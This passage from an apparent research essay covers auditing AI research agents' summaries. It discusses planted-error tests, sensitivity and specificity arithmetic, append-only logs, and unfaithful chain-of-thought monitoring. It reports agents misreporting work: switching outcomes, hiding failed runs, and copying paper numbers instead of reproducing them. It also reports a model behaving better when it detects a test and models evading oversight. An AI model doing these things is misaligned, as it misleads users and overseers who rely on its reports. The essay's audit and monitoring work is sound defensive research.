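Queen, Ciucă and colleagues' *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) found an even larger benefit with a newer judge. They took 50 claims from their own research agent's final report and altered 25 to make the results look better. GPT-5.6-Sol then had to pick out the altered claims. With the agent's full step-by-step record, its F1 score was 0.965. With only the report, the score was 0.27, which implies that it found at most about a third of the altered claims.

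The researchers repeated the test on two other agents whose records were less orderly, and the judge did worse. In one report, the researchers had removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, although the evidence was still in the record, spread over several experiments. Under the coding scheme above, the missing warning is an omission, probably a major one. In another report, only three of six auditors noticed that a coverage figure had been raised from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the obvious file to check only pointed to another file, which held the true value.

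Access to the record therefore helps most with false claims that a single entry can disprove. To catch an omission, the auditor usually has to notice that something is missing and then connect several entries. Queen and colleagues designed the record that did best in their own test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

They also tested the idea with eight human reviewers, who each had an hour to find planted errors in an agent's paper. Four had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four also had the full record and a language model that could search it, and found an average of 3.5. With such small groups, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the study can't separate the effect of the record from that of the language model.

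An agent's description of its own diligence differs from a log, and it can make an auditor's judgments worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations against customers' reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. In the most elaborate version, the assistant claimed to have verified the requirement that the restaurant failed. The judges rejected almost every bad recommendation, but they also rejected more of the good ones. False alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. For one Qwen model they rose from 58% to 96%, while two Claude models changed much less.

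Many of the false alarms occurred because the judges couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling the reviews cut the odds of a false alarm by about two thirds. An audit should therefore label each log entry with the run or file it belongs to, and should not add the agent's own account of its checks to the evidence. The study is less informative about hidden faults, since the reviews that exposed a bad recommendation were always on the screen.

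### A rater who only compares

In journals, junior reviewers who only compared documents caught far more switched outcomes than the usual reviewers did. No one seems to have run an equivalent experiment on model outputs, giving two raters the same record and asking one to assess the work in general and the other only to compare the documents in it. The result from Luo and colleagues suggests that a narrow assignment isn't enough without the right records. Their judge was told to look for one named flaw and given rules for detecting it, but it did no better than guessing until it also had the code and logs.

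Models may be well suited to this kind of audit. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for examining the code and finding discrepancies. One thought the human reviewers were very good and that the AI was better only at checking code. These are individual remarks and do not measure whether AI reviewers have an advantage.

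*ReproBridge* (2026) provides some direct evidence of how much such raters miss. Two AI auditors, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, checked the execution evidence behind numbers that agents had apparently reproduced from published papers. Two people traced 818 outcomes back to the original evidence and agreed on the right verdicts. Against those verdicts, Codex had a recall of 79.5% and Claude 61.5%, while their precision was similar, at 88.6% and 85.7%. An audit that used Claude would find noticeably fewer faults than one that used Codex, and readers would have no reason to suspect this unless someone had checked both against people.

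### Plans and vetoes

A plan fixed before the work starts can show that an agent did not switch outcomes, as well as that it did. Luo and colleagues gave their two systems a pair of equally valid accuracy measures and arranged the test data so that one measure would look better. When a particular measure came first in the prompt, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 where the other one would have looked better. It had chosen the measure while planning, before it had any results. An auditor who saw one of the other 10 runs, where the reported measure did look better, could easily have suspected outcome switching.

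The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 30% to 60% of its runs, depending on the set-up, and instead used others, including some of its own. A dated plan would reveal these changes, which would count as outcome switching unless the paper declared them.

Checking an agent's work against its plan won't expose every gap. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an agent called Kimi Code had a 77% rate of mismatches between its papers and its files, but only a 33% rate between its plans and what it carried out. Auditors who checked only whether the agent had followed its plan would have missed many of the papers that didn't match the files.

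The other evidence for advance plans comes mainly from registered reports, plus one system for brain-imaging agents that withheld nearly all deliberately flawed claims. *ProbeAudit* (2026) proposes that an agent declare its options, acceptable error and budget before it gets any feedback, but its published tests don't include a language model. Liu and colleagues propose that conferences commit to publishing AI-assisted research before the results are known. Their proposal is also untested.

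The power to block a release can force someone to act on a gap, but it doesn't help anyone find one. Forcing action matters with AI reviewers because they don't always act on their own criticism. In BadScientist, some of them raised integrity concerns about a fabricated paper and still scored it high enough for acceptance. Software can enforce a simple rule that an upheld major gap stops the report. The best evidence that the power to block improves the final text comes from a medical research funder, but the criticized claims often survived in journal articles. An agent's false claim could similarly survive in a code comment or a message to another agent.

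Auditors make mistakes too. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a project to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, a leading AI conference. The project's organizers withdrew one accusation after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. A blocked developer should therefore have a chance to reply.

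*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) suggests a way to reduce the need for vetoes. The conference would use the author's submitted code to generate the text that reviewers read. Authors could improve the code or object, but couldn't edit the text. For an agent, the equivalent would be software that puts the test results and the number of runs at the top of the closing report. This is only a proposal, but it would make it much harder for the invented agent to hide its other 11 runs.

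### One audit from start to finish

The procedure below combines these designs for an auditor with access to the logs. Its parts come from studies of journals and models, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. Fix the codes. Before reading any outputs, the auditor writes down the seven codes, the severity rules, who the reader is and what would count as success on each kind of task.
2. Sample the eligible set. Software searches the logs for runs with something unfavourable to disclose, such as a failed test, an unread file or repeated experiments. The auditor draws cases from these at random, along with a smaller sample of the other runs in case the search missed some.
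3. Plant known gaps. A colleague takes summaries that are known to be fair and spoils some of them, for example by deleting a warning or replacing an average with the best score.
4. Use two blinded raters. They don't know which model wrote a summary, which gaps are planted or what the other rater has decided.
5. Adjudicate. The raters discuss their disagreements, and a third person settles the rest. "Cannot tell" remains an option, and the developer may point out errors.
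6. Report intervals. The auditor publishes the gap rate with its margin of error, the raters' agreement before any discussion, and the share of planted gaps they caught.

The search in the second step has to use the logs, because a misleading summary is likely to hide the failure that makes the case eligible. Planted gaps may be easier to find than real ones. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor on real cases that people had found by hand, and an auditor could add some of these cases to the planted ones.

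The raters should write down what the record supports before they open the summary, because the summary may influence what they find. The study of reproducibility audits describes a benchmark in which AI agents had to reproduce published results. When materials were missing, the agents sometimes just returned the numbers from the paper.

Two raters also have to be independent. Chen, Zheng and colleagues had people label a sample of the judges' reasons, and discarded one set of labels because it matched another so closely (a kappa of 0.99) that it seemed to have been copied.

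The last step matters even if the raters find nothing. Suppose they find no gaps in 300 randomly chosen cases. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 clean cases would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

so a rate near 1% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. This assumes that the raters never miss a gap. If they catch only 80% of them, the upper limit rises to about 1.2%. It rises further if many of the cases come from the same few tasks, because an agent that reports fairly on a task once will probably do so again.

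### How many flags would be right?

Rare gaps create a problem even for a fairly good rater. Suppose a rater checks 10,000 summaries, 5% of which contain a gap. The rater's sensitivity, the share of gaps flagged, is 80%. The specificity, the share of sound summaries passed, is 90%. The rater then flags 400 of the 500 misleading summaries, but also 950 of the 9,500 sound ones. Only 400 of the 1,350 flags are correct:

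$$\frac{400}{400 + 950} \approx 30\%$$

Reviewers in one journal study took a median of 28 minutes to compare a clinical trial with its registration. At that rate, people would spend 630 hours checking those flags.

The auditor can improve the result by counting a gap only if two raters flag it, or by searching for eligible cases first. The table assumes that the raters make errors independently and that all 500 gaps are among 1,000 eligible summaries.

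| Method | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct | Gaps missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rater, all 10,000 summaries | 1,350 | 400 | 30% | 100 |
| Two raters must both flag, all 10,000 | 415 | 320 | 77% | 180 |
| One rater, 1,000 eligible summaries | 450 | 400 | 89% | 100 |

Starting with the eligible set is clearly better here because it removes most false alarms without losing any gaps, though in practice the search will miss some eligible cases. Requiring two flags means missing 80 more gaps, and it will help less than the table indicates if both raters make mistakes on the same difficult summaries.

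The judge that Luo and colleagues tested was less accurate than this imaginary rater. At its error rates with code and logs, about 12% of its flags on the 10,000 summaries would be correct. With only the paper, the figure would be 5.3%, barely better than picking summaries at random, since 5% of them are misleading.

A high number of false flags doesn't prevent an auditor from estimating the overall gap rate. If $q$ is the share of summaries flagged, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then the estimated rate is

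$$p = \frac{q + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.135 + 0.90 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.05$$

The correction works only if the auditor knows the specificity quite precisely. If it were 88%, the same flags would imply a gap rate of 2.2%, less than half the rate implied by a specificity of 90%. Planted gaps measure only sensitivity, so the auditor also needs summaries that people have carefully verified as fair. Measuring a specificity of about 90% to within two percentage points takes around 860 such summaries, which may be the most expensive part of the audit.

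### What outsiders can check

Few auditors could carry out the full procedure on a leading commercial model, because they would see the provider's summary instead of the working reasoning. If that summary omitted half of the relevant admissions, a rater with 80% sensitivity would find 200 of the 500 gaps instead of 400. The planted gaps wouldn't reveal the loss, because the auditor can plant them only in material the provider has already summarized.

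One solution is for independent evaluators to work inside a developer and test its safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes this and mentions a first pilot with OpenAI. The proposal is about whether a developer's monitors would notice its own agents misbehaving, but the same access would let an evaluator compare a model's working reasoning with the summary users read.

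Customers who run agents on their own systems can at least keep the execution record, but they need to protect it from later changes, including any the agent makes. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) recommends append-only logs with linked hashes of the entries. An auditor could then tell whether someone had removed an entry's contents or the event had never happened.

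Better access won't help if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in one artificial environment. An auditor can reduce this problem by sampling work the model has already done for ordinary users, but usually only the developer has a large sample of that work, and users may not want strangers to read it. The procedure above plants gaps in the summaries that raters read, so the model never sees them. Planted hints are more likely to reveal the test, because the model has to read them.

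### Reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer

Even full access to the working reasoning may not reveal why a model gave its answer, because the model may settle on the answer before it writes the argument. Li, Yang and colleagues examined this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), using nine open models and seven reasoning tests. After each reasoning step, they estimated from the model's internal activity how much probability it gave to the correct answer, and treated the model as committed if that probability was above 30%. They then checked whether the text had stated the answer yet.

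The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps on average. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the model kept writing after its internal estimate had stopped changing. When the researchers replaced the text of such steps, the models' accuracy barely changed, so much of that reasoning apparently didn't contribute to the answer.

The 61.9% doesn't measure honesty, because a person who immediately sees the answer to an easy question and then explains it would also score poorly. Agreement ranged from 4% to 92% across combinations of model and test. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't directly show when a model settles on a wrong answer from a hint.

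Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* addresses that last problem by predicting the option the model will finally choose, whether or not it is correct. The researchers trained small programs, called probes, to predict this choice from the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and some smaller models. They also had another language model guess the choice from the text written so far. On easier questions that mainly tested recall, the probes could often identify the choice from the start, well before the other language model could. On harder science questions, both predicted poorly at first and improved together, so the written reasoning on those questions seems to have been a better account of how the model reached its answer.

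An audit is most likely to miss an influence when the question is easy for the model. The model might accept a professor's suggested answer immediately, then write a page of chemistry to support it. Execution records are less vulnerable because the model doesn't have a test's output until the test runs, though it may already have decided how to describe the result.

The problem may also be getting worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

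An incomplete record can still expose many gaps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, argues that monitoring the working reasoning misses some misbehaviour, as all known oversight methods do, but is promising enough to use alongside them. The working reasoning is also useful for auditing summaries, because if it shows that the model followed a hint and the answer gives another explanation, the user has been misled, whatever else the reasoning leaves out. The gaps an audit finds this way are real, though it will undercount them because the reasoning won't always mention the hint.

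Young's comparison found thousands of candidate gaps, even though some of the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In an informal note that gives a personal view and not the institute's, Taylor judges that when today's models deliberately do something bad, people can usually catch them, for instance by reading the reasoning. Taylor warns that this may get harder, because more capable models will be better at evading oversight and their work will be harder for people to understand.
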